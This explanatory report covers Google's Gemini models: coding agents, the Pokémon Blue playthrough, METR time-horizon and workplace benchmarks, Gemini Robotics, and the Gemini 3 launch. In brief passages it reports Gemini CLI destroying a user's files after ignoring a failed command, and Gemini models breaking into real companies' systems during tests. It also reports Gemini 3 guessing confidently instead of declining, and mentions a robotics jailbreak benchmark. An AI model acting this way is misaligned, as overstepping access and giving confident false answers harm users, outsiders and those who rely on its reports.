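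Jules reads a project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, then proposes a plan and carries it out under a developer's supervision. It works on a copy of the project in Google's data centres and submits its changes for approval, so the developer can do something else in the meantime. Google opened Jules for public testing in May 2025 and ended the test phase in August.

At the 2.0 launch, Google also reported that an agent built on 2.0 Flash had repaired 51.8% of the software faults in SWE-bench Verified. The agent generated hundreds of possible solutions and chose among them using tests and the model's evaluation. With a single attempt per fault, 2.0 Flash scored 21.4%.

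### Gemini CLI, computer use and Antigravity

In June 2025 Google released Gemini CLI, an open-source agent that programmers run in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. It can read and change files and run programs on the user's own machine, so its mistakes can do damage. In July the product manager Anuraag Gupta described how it had destroyed files while reorganising a folder. According to Gupta, the command to create a new folder failed, but Gemini carried on as if the folder existed. It tried to move the files there one by one, and Windows instead gave each file the same name, so each overwrote the one before. Checking the result of the first command would have prevented the loss. Agents with such access can also harm outsiders, and in 2026 Gemini models broke into real companies' systems during tests.

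In October 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model for operating browsers, to developers. The model receives a screenshot and a record of recent actions, and returns an action such as a click at a given position. The developer's software performs the action and sends back a new screenshot. Google reported a score of 88.9% on the WebVoyager benchmark, five points higher than Mariner's. But Browserbase, a company that runs browsers for AI agents, measured 79.9%.

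Antigravity, which Google launched with Gemini 3 in November 2025, gives agents a code editor, a terminal and a browser. An agent can write a web page, open it and click through it to see whether it works. The agent also saves plans, screenshots and recordings for the user to check. By November 2026, Google was previewing teams of agents that divide up a project and review one another's work, according to Franzen's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available* (2026).

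Google's tools had improved, but its models were still weak at coding in mid-2026. Gemini 4 largely closed the gap with rival models. On Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, Gemini 4 Argon scored 57% in Artificial Analysis' tests, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra scored 59% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 64%. A month later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon second among coding agents. Carbon scored 59 with the terminal version of Antigravity, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 with Anthropic's Claude Code.

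### Gemini plays Pokémon

The best-documented long run by a Gemini agent is a playthrough of Pokémon Blue, a 1996 video game in which the player explores towns, caves and mazes and has to win a long series of battles. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt in March 2025. Gemini finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours. The Gemini Team analysed the run in their technical report on the 2.5 models.

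Zhang's harness gave Gemini a lot of help. Gemini received screenshots but was bad at reading the Game Boy's coarse graphics, so the harness took information directly from the game's memory and turned it into text. Gemini played about equally well when Zhang removed the screenshots for part of the game. The harness also kept a map of every square Gemini had seen, with labels for water, grass and exits.

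A second copy of Gemini reviewed the main copy's play every 25 turns and pointed out errors, and another planned routes. Zhang added a third helper for boulder-pushing puzzles after Gemini had solved two of the four in one cave by itself and made slow progress on the other two. Every 100 turns the harness replaced the detailed history with a summary, and every 1,000 turns it condensed the summaries.

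Zhang changed this set-up during the first run whenever Gemini got stuck, so the 813-hour total partly reflects Zhang's work. A second run, which began on 22 May, used a newer version of 2.5 Pro and a harness that Zhang left unchanged. It took 406.5 hours. The second run is better evidence of what the model could do unattended, though Zhang had designed the harness around this game's obstacles. Zhang warned against comparing the result with a similar project for Anthropic's Claude, because the two models had different tools and information.

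Gemini mostly failed at keeping track of a long task. In Pokémon Blue, guards block certain roads until they get a drink. In a later remake the right drink is tea, which does not exist in Pokémon Blue. Gemini had apparently learned the remake's rule in training and spent many hours looking for tea. For the second run, Zhang told it to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, which prevented several such errors.

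False beliefs were especially hard to remove once they entered Gemini's goals and summaries, a problem the Gemini Team call "context poisoning". Each time Gemini planned, it treated the mistake as fact and kept pursuing an impossible goal. At one point it considered walking in and out of a house to try to get a guard to move. It also sometimes let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, because the game then returns the player to a safe place.

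When its Pokémon were close to fainting, Gemini's reasoning kept repeating the need to heal them or escape, and the model sometimes stopped using the route planner. Viewers learned to recognise this pattern, which the team called simulated panic.

When the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, a tenth of the model's context window, Gemini tended to repeat earlier actions instead of making new plans. The summaries reduced this problem but could also preserve false beliefs. These observations come from one game and one harness, and the Gemini Team called the point about long histories anecdotal.

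### How long a task can Gemini complete?

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people first do the tasks, which are mostly in software, so that METR knows how long each one takes a human. METR then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. This length is a measure of difficulty, and the agent usually finishes much faster than a person would.

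METR put Gemini 2.5 Pro's time horizon at 39 minutes in 2025, less than half that of OpenAI's o3. Gemini 3 Pro reached almost four hours on an enlarged set of tasks. This increase meant handling harder tasks as well as longer ones. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results of 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally difficult for AI, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond half an hour.

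The next table gives METR's figures for models from early 2026, as Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists them. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |

Claude was ahead at 50% reliability and Gemini at 80%, but the intervals overlap so much that neither lead is certain. The 80% results matter more to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it.

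If failures came only from a constant risk of error at each step, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. In the table it is roughly a quarter for Gemini and a tenth for Claude, so the simple arithmetic about steps is incomplete. A model probably fails some tasks however often it tries and solves others of the same length every time, a pattern METR found with GPT-5.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have since improved rapidly at skills relevant to AI research and have become harder to measure. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with Google's and OpenAI's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability,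 the benchmark estimate was 41 times Google's internal figure and 33 times OpenAI's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam used extrapolations rather than METR's direct measurements, but even a much smaller gap would make a horizon of many hours a poor guide to unsupervised work in a real company.

### How valuable is the work?

Other tests use tasks that companies pay professionals to do. In APEX-Agents, agents do several hours' worth of work in investment banking, corporate law or consulting. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports a score of 67.8% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 75.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, each with a margin of error of about five points. Claude models took the other four places in the top five, so Google's smaller and cheaper Flash line was competitive on this test before Gemini 4.

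Gemini 4 Carbon came second of 18 models in ORGWorld, which simulates nine-hour workdays with changing duties and company rules. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Carbon completed 55.4% of the days, compared with 69.6% for Claude Fable 5.2. Thirteen of the other models completed less than 20%.

Carbon did much worse on GDPx, a set of 206 very hard tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 19.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 16.4% for Fable 5.2 and 10.9% for Carbon, which ranked fifth. The comparison probably overstates Google's relative performance, because safety filters stopped the OpenAI and Anthropic models from attempting some tasks. Gemini 4 Neon scored highest in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute largely to its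 rivals' refusals.

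## How do Gemini models control robots?

Since March 2025 Google has adapted Gemini for robots, mostly as a pair of models. An embodied-reasoning (ER) model plans the task and checks progress, and a vision-language-action model turns each step into movements. In November 2026 Google reported that a humanoid robot using such a pair had sorted parts on car production lines with a 96% success rate. Google ran almost all the published tests itself. Most of its safety tests measure how well a model recognises danger, not how safely a robot arm moves.

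### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Gemini could already process images and words in one sequence, and Google trained it further to produce movements too. A movement is a list of numbers, such as a target position for each joint and how far to close the gripper.

The model learns these numbers from people. For the first version, operators spent 12 months steering a fleet of two-armed ALOHA 2 robots by remote control through thousands of tasks, according to the technical report *Gemini Robotics* (2025). The recordings show how the operators moved the arms in each situation, and training brings the model's predictions closer to those movements.

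Google also included web documents, code, images and video in the training data to help the model handle unfamiliar requests. In one test, the instruction was to put "the Japanese fish delicacy" in a lunch box, so the model had to match that phrase to the sushi.

### Why the robot needs a model of its own

Large models often take seconds to respond, and they need hardware that may not fit on a robot. If a model takes two seconds to respond to a camera image, a robot hand moving at 20 centimetres per second will be 40 centimetres from where the image showed it.

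Google therefore split the first Gemini Robotics model into two parts. The larger part, the backbone, runs in a data centre and interprets the images and the instruction. Google distilled it from the ER model and cut its response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The other part, the decoder, runs on the robot's own computer and turns the backbone's output into movements.

The system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into movement commands. Each pass produces a chunk of successive movements rather than one, so the robot can carry out 50 commands per second instead of four. While the system processes a new image, the arm makes about a dozen movements based on older ones. This works for folding cloth, but the delay matters more when objects move quickly, since a falling glass drops about 30 centimetres in 250 milliseconds.

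### Packing a lunch box, step by step

The ER model is a version of Gemini with extra training in spatial understanding. It can give the coordinates of an object in a picture, suggest where to grip it and call tools such as Google Search. In the system that *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes, the action model is another of its tools, and the two work in a loop much like a software agent's. A request to pack a lunch box would go through the system like this:

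1. The ER model receives the request and the camera images, locates the bread, grapes and containers, and divides the job into steps. It can look things up first. In Google's own example, packing a suitcase for London, it checks the weather forecast.
2. It sends the action model one step in ordinary language, such as "put the bread in the plastic bag".
3. The action model breaks this into movements lasting a few seconds each and produces the commands for the arms. It can also write out a short thought first, such as "move the gripper to the left".
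4. The ER model checks new images. If the bread is in the bag, it sends the next step. If the bread has slipped out, it can change the plan.

The ER model can also control a robot without an action model by writing code that moves the grippers to given positions. Google tested this in simulation, with 50 attempts at each of seven tasks. The first ER model succeeded in 53% of attempts, compared with 27% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model Google developed it from. When the ER model was given ten demonstrations in its context window and produced the gripper positions directly, it succeeded in 65% of attempts.

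When the ER model controlled a real robot by writing code, it failed all nine attempts to fold a dress, mostly because its grips were not precise enough. With demonstrations, it succeeded in five of nine attempts. Its strength was locating things. On a test of pointing at parts of objects, it scored 71.3% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16.2%. But at finding free space to put something down, it scored 45.0% and Molmo, a specialised pointing model, scored 63.8%.

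### What the first action model could do

Google announced the first ER and action models on 12 March 2025. It compared the action model with two others that it trained on the same mix of data. The first was its own reconstruction of π0, a model from the start-up Physical Intelligence. This reconstruction did better in Google's tests than the version Physical Intelligence had released. The second was a diffusion policy, which starts with random movements and refines them in stages.

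Gemini had an advantage in this comparison because it used a data centre, while both competitors ran on a workstation with a single graphics card. The results therefore show what a much larger model can add, but not whether Google's method is better at the same size.

Without task-specific training, Gemini Robotics succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of 20 short tasks. It was the only one of the three models compared that ever wrapped a wire around a pair of headphones. Inserting a shoelace remained very difficult.

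For longer tasks, Google trained specialised versions on 2,000 to 5,000 demonstrations per task. Across six tasks, including folding an origami fox and playing cards, these versions succeeded 79% of the time on average. The version trained to pack a lunch box succeeded in all 20 trials of a task that took more than two minutes and included sliding bread into a narrow plastic bag and zipping it shut. Its true success rate could still be below 100%, because a robot that succeeds 90% of the time has a 12% chance of completing 20 trials in a row.

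Google also trained a model on only the specialised demonstrations, without the broad robot training, and it failed at all six tasks. This is good evidence that experience with thousands of other tasks helped. Gemini's advantage over competing models was less consistent. The diffusion policy did about as well on the easier long tasks, such as scooping nuts. When Google gave the models at most 100 demonstrations of a new short task, Gemini succeeded more than 70% of the time on seven of eight tasks, but π0 did slightly better on two.

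### One model for several bodies

A movement that works for one robot may not work for another with longer arms or a different hand. Google's March 2025 action model therefore needed further training for each new robot body. The version trained for an industrial robot with two Franka arms had an average success rate of 63% on its tasks.

In June 2025 Google released Gemini Robotics On-Device, which runs on the robot and so avoids network delays. It still needed separate parameters for each type of robot.

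Gemini Robotics 1.5, released that September, used the same parameters to control ALOHA, the Franka robot and Apptronik's humanoid, Apollo. Google used a new model design and training method, called Motion Transfer, to help the model learn what the movements of different robots have in common. Google tested this by giving each robot tasks that appeared in the training data only for another type of robot. Gemini Robotics 1.5 completed some of these tasks without further training, while models trained on data from only one type of robot did poorly.

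How much a robot benefited from other robots' data depended on how much data it already had. ALOHA had plenty, and the other robots' data helped it little until Google added Motion Transfer. Apollo, a humanoid, had very little, so it gained most from the other robots' data, but Motion Transfer added less. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* suggests that a humanoid's body may be too different from the other robots' bodies for Motion Transfer to match their movements well.

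Google evaluated the 1.5 action model on 230 tasks. The model improved on Google's earlier ones, some of which had trained on less data, but Google did not compare it with anyone else's models.

Gemini Robotics 2, released on 30 July 2026, extended control from a humanoid's upper body to its whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes the humanoid Apollo 2 taking a watering can from a table, walking a few steps and putting it in a bin on a low shelf. A new on-device model could adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

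Constantin (2026) noted in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* that dexterity still lagged behind the other advances. Success rates on tasks using multi-fingered hands ranged from 32% to 92%. Parada also acknowledged that the robots needed to move faster.

### Knowing when a step is finished

Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps, was built on Gemini 3.5 Flash and released the same day as Gemini Robotics 2. Google worked on keeping the model from moving to the next step too early, a mistake that may leave a robot carrying an open bag of grapes across the room. The model follows continuous video and can plan the next step while the robot is still moving.

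*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports two tests of how well the model tracks a task's progress. In one, the model had to place each video frame in one of five stages, from 0–20% complete to 80–100%. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and did better than the other models Google tested. In the other, it had to find a key moment, such as when to stop pouring coffee. It scored 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. That error is small enough for deciding when to start the next step, but pouring for an extra second could overfill a cup.

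ER 2 can also coordinate several robots. They share a description of the job and pass parts of it to one another, so a wheeled robot can do indoor work and leave uneven ground to a humanoid. Google demonstrated this with Apollo 2 and a Franka robot. Hansen and Xu give no success rate for this coordination, so its reliability is hard to judge.

### The test in Mercedes-Benz factories

Google released its newest action model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, on 10 November 2026. It had tested the model on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists some of the largest improvements over an earlier model:

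| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Closing a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% |

These examples are not typical. Success rates rose by 30% to 100% relative to the earlier model, depending on the type of task, while the rate for the tongs rose twentyfold. The robots also worked 20% to 30% faster.

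Gemini 4 Argon helped train the robots by building realistic simulations from pictures of real scenes and generating thousands of variations for practice. It also analyzed videos of failed attempts and suggested causes. Google tested the proposed fixes in simulation and on real robots.

The factory trial took place on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2 picked metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. An ER model tracked the job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance improved considerably after a few weeks of extra training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the production line.

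The 96% success rate is promising, but according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google did not disclose the number of trials, how long the task took or the pace of the line. If the rate applies to each bracket, the robot would get a set of ten entirely right only 66% of the time, and a factory would need a person or another machine to catch the errors.

### Robot makers and competing models

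Early testers of Gemini Robotics included Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools. Apptronik has supplied the humanoids for much of Google's published work. Google and Boston Dynamics worked together on a demonstration in which ER 2 directs Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a snack.

Google shares its planners more widely than its action models. ER 1.5 was the first Gemini Robotics model open to all developers, according to Byrne and Xia's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (2025). Developers can connect it to another company's action model. As of November 2026, Google offered Gemini Robotics 2.5 only to its robotics partners.

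Google's split between a planner and an action model is a common design for humanoids, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026). The website devtake.pages.dev lists OpenAI, Physical Intelligence, Skild and Figure among the companies moving towards it. Google's clearest advantage is that it can build its planner on a general Gemini model and update that planner as Gemini improves.

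It is unclear whether Google's robots also move better than competitors'. Google compared its first action model with π0, but it compared versions 1.5 and 2.5 with its own earlier models or an unnamed baseline. Success rates from different companies are not comparable, because a slightly stiffer bag or a different gripper can make the same task much harder.

### What the ASIMOV tests measure

A robot can cause harm by carrying out a harmless-sounding instruction, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Google's ASIMOV tests check whether a model identifies such dangers. The first set, from March 2025, includes questions based on real injury reports. In one, an 82-year-old is reaching for a mug on a high shelf, and the instruction is to balance on a chair. The model classifies the instruction as safe or unsafe, and Google compares its answer with human judgements.

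Both Gemini 2.0 Flash and the first ER model did well on these questions, according to *Gemini Robotics*. They did worse when a prompt told them to treat desirable actions as undesirable and vice versa. Google reduced this problem with further training and written safety rules.

Later versions of ASIMOV more closely match what a robot does. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues introduce ASIMOV-2.0, which covers common-sense questions such as whether a box is too heavy to lift. ASIMOV-Agentic, released with Gemini Robotics 2, tests whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when it is uncertain.

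In November 2026 Google added ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous instructions as normal requests. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that the test is open source. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of the attacks and ER 2 resisted 82%, so a robot that uses ER 2 as its planner would have the weaker protection. Argon's score does not apply to Gemini Robotics 2.5, the model that moved the arms in the factory.

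Even a perfect ASIMOV score would not make a robot safe, because the tests mostly concern decisions and many accidents come from movement, such as an arm pushing too hard or a gripper dropping a knife. *Gemini Robotics* states that action models need separate low-level controls to avoid collisions and limit force. Gemini Robotics 2.5 adds a method that adjusts the robot's movements around nearby hazards as it works. Google reported that safe task completion rose by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people, but 智东西 gives only these increases, not how often the robot still failed.

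ER 2 can also stop a humanoid when someone comes close and restart it once the area is clear. However, Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that stopping for people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport.

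## Did Gemini 3 put Google back in the lead in late 2025?

When Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, it outscored every other available general model on most tests, including independent ones. OpenAI caught up in December, less than a month later. Gemini 3 Pro also did not lead in everything, as Anthropic's Claude was slightly better at fixing software and Gemini 3 Pro usually guessed at questions it could not answer correctly. The Gemini app gained hundreds of millions of users around this time, but it grew fastest before Gemini 3.

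### A new model, in Search on the first day

Gemini 3 Pro was a new mixture-of-experts model, which Google described in the model card as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". In Google's own risk tests, it stayed below all the danger levels in the company's safety policy.

Cai reported for Reuters that at launch Google stressed that Gemini 3 was immediately available in products that make money, such as Search. Everyone could use it in the Gemini app, but in Search it was at first limited to Pro and Ultra subscribers using AI Mode. AI Overviews, the short answers above ordinary search results, had two billion monthly users but did not get Gemini 3 until late January 2026, according to Pichai in *Q4 earnings call*.

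### The scores

The table shows some of the results Google DeepMind published at launch. ARC Prize, the organisation behind ARC-AGI-2, verified the scores for that test.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam, no tools) | 37.5% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 13.7% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
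| Hard contest mathematics (MathArena Apex) | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 31.1% | 4.9% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| Understanding computer screens (ScreenSpot-Pro) | 72.7% | 11.4% | 3.5% | 36.2% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA Verified) | 72.1% | 54.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% |
| Tasks in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 54.2% | 32.6% | 47.6% | 42.8% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 76.2% | 59.6% | 76.3% | 77.2% |

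SWE-bench Verified was the only test in Google's full comparison on which Gemini 3 Pro trailed a rival. Some of Gemini's leads were very large. On Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, Gemini finished with an average of $5,478, compared with $3,839 for Claude and $1,473 for GPT-5.1.

VentureBeat quoted Yi Tay, a researcher at Google DeepMind, calling Gemini 3 Pro "the best model in the world, by a crazy wide margin!" Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) also ranked it first, but only three points ahead of GPT-5.1 on an index that combines ten tests. Google gave Artificial Analysis early access to the model, but the firm ran the tests itself. Gemini 3 Pro came first on five of the ten, in science, general knowledge and programming. It scored 73 overall, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60 and ranked ninth.

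The new model used fewer tokens than 2.5 Pro to complete the tests, but its price per token was higher, so running the whole set cost 12% more. Only a few models were as expensive.

### What people preferred

Google also pointed to LMArena, a website that ranks models by human votes. A visitor types a request, gets answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns these votes into chess-style ratings. Gemini 3 Pro took first place with 1,501 points.

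Only the difference between two ratings matters. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, its expected share of the votes is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model with a 20-point lead therefore wins about 53% of direct comparisons, and one with a 50-point lead wins about 57%, so the top model on such a list can lose to the second almost half the time.

LMArena's votes measure which answer people prefer, and people can't always tell whether an answer is correct. In a note introducing Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu's launch post, Pichai wrote that 2.5 Pro had topped LMArena for more than six months. Artificial Analysis ranked the same model ninth in November. Google therefore regained or extended its lead in popularity, but it had never led the Artificial Analysis index before.

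### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

Two days before the Gemini 3 launch, Artificial Analysis introduced a test of how models behave when they lack knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) describes 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, which models answer from memory. The firm reports three figures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
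- The hallucination rate looks only at the questions it did not answer correctly, and is the share of these for which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining.
- The index adds a point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores questions the model declines. It runs from −100 to 100.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest index score on an AI reliability benchmark, 13, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. But its hallucination rate was 88%, compared with 48% for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

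An 88% hallucination rate does not mean that 88% of its answers were wrong. The index and the hallucination rate together determine how many questions each model got right and wrong:

| Result, calculated from the published figures | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | about 54% | about 36% |
| Wrong | about 41% | about 31% |
| Declined | about 6% | about 33% |

Gemini answered many more questions correctly, but when it lacked the answer, it almost never declined to give one. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a correct one, and Gemini scores higher. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, Claude comes out slightly ahead. That ratio is plausible for medical or legal questions, where a confident false answer may do more harm than having to look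 something up.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had guessed in a similar way, so this was an old problem that Google had not fixed. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model that Google released on 17 December and made the app's default, had a hallucination rate of 91%, according to TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that Google built the model on 3 Pro's "reasoning foundation". Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, had a rate 38 percentage points lower than 3 Pro's, which suggests that the model's design did not make the guessing unavoidable.

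### "Code red" at OpenAI

On 1 December 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, according to The Information and The Wall Street Journal. Oreskovic (2025) explained that this was the highest of OpenAI's three alert levels and that the threat was Google and its new Gemini model. AFP's *OpenAI declares ChatGPT 'code red' over stiff competition* (2025) reported that Altman wrote that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and postponed other projects, including a plan for advertising. Goldman (2025) recalled that Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

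The memo is good evidence that OpenAI took Google seriously, since a company needs a strong reason to delay new revenue. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the models. According to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Orders ‘Code Red’ at OpenAI*, Altman wanted product improvements that would make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and more personal. The article gives both Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as reasons for the alarm.

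The share price of Alphabet, Google's parent company, also rose strongly that autumn, but Alphabet is a search, advertising and cloud business as well as an AI laboratory. Three weeks before the Gemini 3 launch, it announced its first quarter with more than $100 billion in revenue and a 46% rise in its backlog of cloud orders since the previous quarter. Either result would have given investors a reason to buy the shares even without a new model.

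Developers' choices are more informative, because developers can switch between models fairly easily. Pichai said in February that Gemini 3 Pro had, since its launch, processed three times as many tokens per day as 2.5 Pro. Longer answers probably don't explain the increase, because the newer model used fewer tokens on the same tests.

### Coding agents and the rivals' replies

Gemini 3 Pro's weakness in coding was narrow at first. It led Artificial Analysis' tests of programming problems and scientific code, and it came first on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages that models build. It did less well when it had to work through a task with tools. Artificial Analysis ranked it second on both a hard set of terminal tasks and a test of handling customer requests for a telecoms company. On SWE-bench Verified, it trailed Claude by one point, or five of the 500 faults in the test. That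 gap is too small to show that Claude was much better, but Google did not lead in the kind of agent that software companies were paying for.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 within two weeks of Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December. The website Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 at its highest thinking level matched Gemini 3 Pro's 73 points on the Artificial Analysis index, with Opus 4.5 at 70. Artificial Analysis then replaced three of the index's ten tests, which the best models had nearly mastered, with less familiar ones that included practical office work. On the new version, GPT-5.2 scored 51, Opus 4.5 scored 49, and Gemini 3 Pro came third. The models had not changed, so a lead of two or three points depends partly on which tests are averaged.

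On launch day, Albergotti (2025) pointed out in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* that AI companies regularly overtake one another. Google returned to first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, four points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. It fell behind again later that year.

### Why was Gemini 3 Pro so much better than 2.5 Pro?

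Better pre-training has the most evidence of the usual explanations for Gemini 3 Pro's improvement. The model's score on short factual questions rose from 54.5% to 72.1%, and longer reasoning does little for such questions. Artificial Analysis found that accuracy on its own knowledge test rises with total parameter count, and said Gemini 3 Pro's clear lead on that test suggests it may be much larger than its competitors. Google credited architectural changes for part of the improvement.

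Pre-training probably does not explain all of the improvement. Google also used reinforcement learning with problem-solving and theorem-proving data, which could account for much of the gain in contest mathematics. Google did not disclose the model's size or publish a comparison that separates the two stages, so nobody outside the company can say how much each contributed.

Google's chips are a weaker explanation for the scores. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on TPUs, but it had also used them for every earlier generation, including those that trailed OpenAI's models. Rivals can rent TPUs too, and in October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of them (Pichai, 2025, *Q3 earnings call*). The chips may well have helped with speed and cost. Artificial Analysis measured Gemini 3 Pro at 128 output tokens per second, faster than GPT-5.1, and suggested TPUs as a possible reason. Google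 cut the cost of serving a unit of Gemini output by 78% during 2025, but Pichai attributed this to better models, greater efficiency and fuller use of the machines, and didn't say how much came from the chips.

The reach of Google's products explains how quickly people got access to the model, but not why it scored well. That reach may have helped its scores indirectly, because the model card lists data from users of Google products among the training material. Google has not published evidence that this data gave Gemini an advantage.

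### Nano Banana and the growth of the app

The Gemini app's biggest success of 2025 came from Nano Banana, an image model officially called Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which Google released in late August. Users could upload photographs and edit them step by step with ordinary instructions, for example to put the same person in a different setting. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the app, announced on 4 September that people had edited more than 200 million images and that over 10 million Nano Banana users were new to the app, according to 9to5Google (2025). Storyboard18's *Nano Banana effect* (2025) put the number of new users at 23 million by 9 September. Tom's Guide's *Gemini is now #1 in the App Store* reported that Gemini was the most popular app in Apple's App Store a few days later.

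Many people used Nano Banana to turn photos of themselves into pictures of plastic figurines. Woodward said this began with an influencer in Thailand and spread to Vietnam and Indonesia. Briefly's *Google Gemini exec says Nano Banana made its app a hit*, which reproduces parts of a Business Insider interview, adds that many of these users later used Gemini for other tasks. The app's audience also became younger and less predominantly male.

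The next table gives the monthly users that Google announced at each date.

| Date | Monthly users of the Gemini app |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 400 million |
| July 2025 | 450 million |
| October 2025 | more than 650 million |
| February 2026 | more than 750 million |
| May 2026 | more than 900 million |
| July 2026 | 950 million |
| August 2026 | more than 1 billion |

The Gemini app gained 200 million monthly users between July and October 2025, before Gemini 3 was released. It gained another 100 million over roughly the next three months, which included the Gemini 3 launch. Nano Banana is the most likely cause of the faster growth before the launch, although Google counted only 23 million new users in the tool's first two weeks, about an eighth of that gain.

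### Why a billion users do not make a better model

Convenience is an important reason people use a chatbot, besides its ability. SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) notes that Gemini comes built into Android, Chrome, Search and Google's office software, and has been replacing the older Google Assistant. Many people therefore became users without choosing Gemini over a competitor. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) reports just over 100 million users on Apple's mobile devices, where Google does not control what comes preinstalled. Google has not said what counts as a monthly user or how many people pay.

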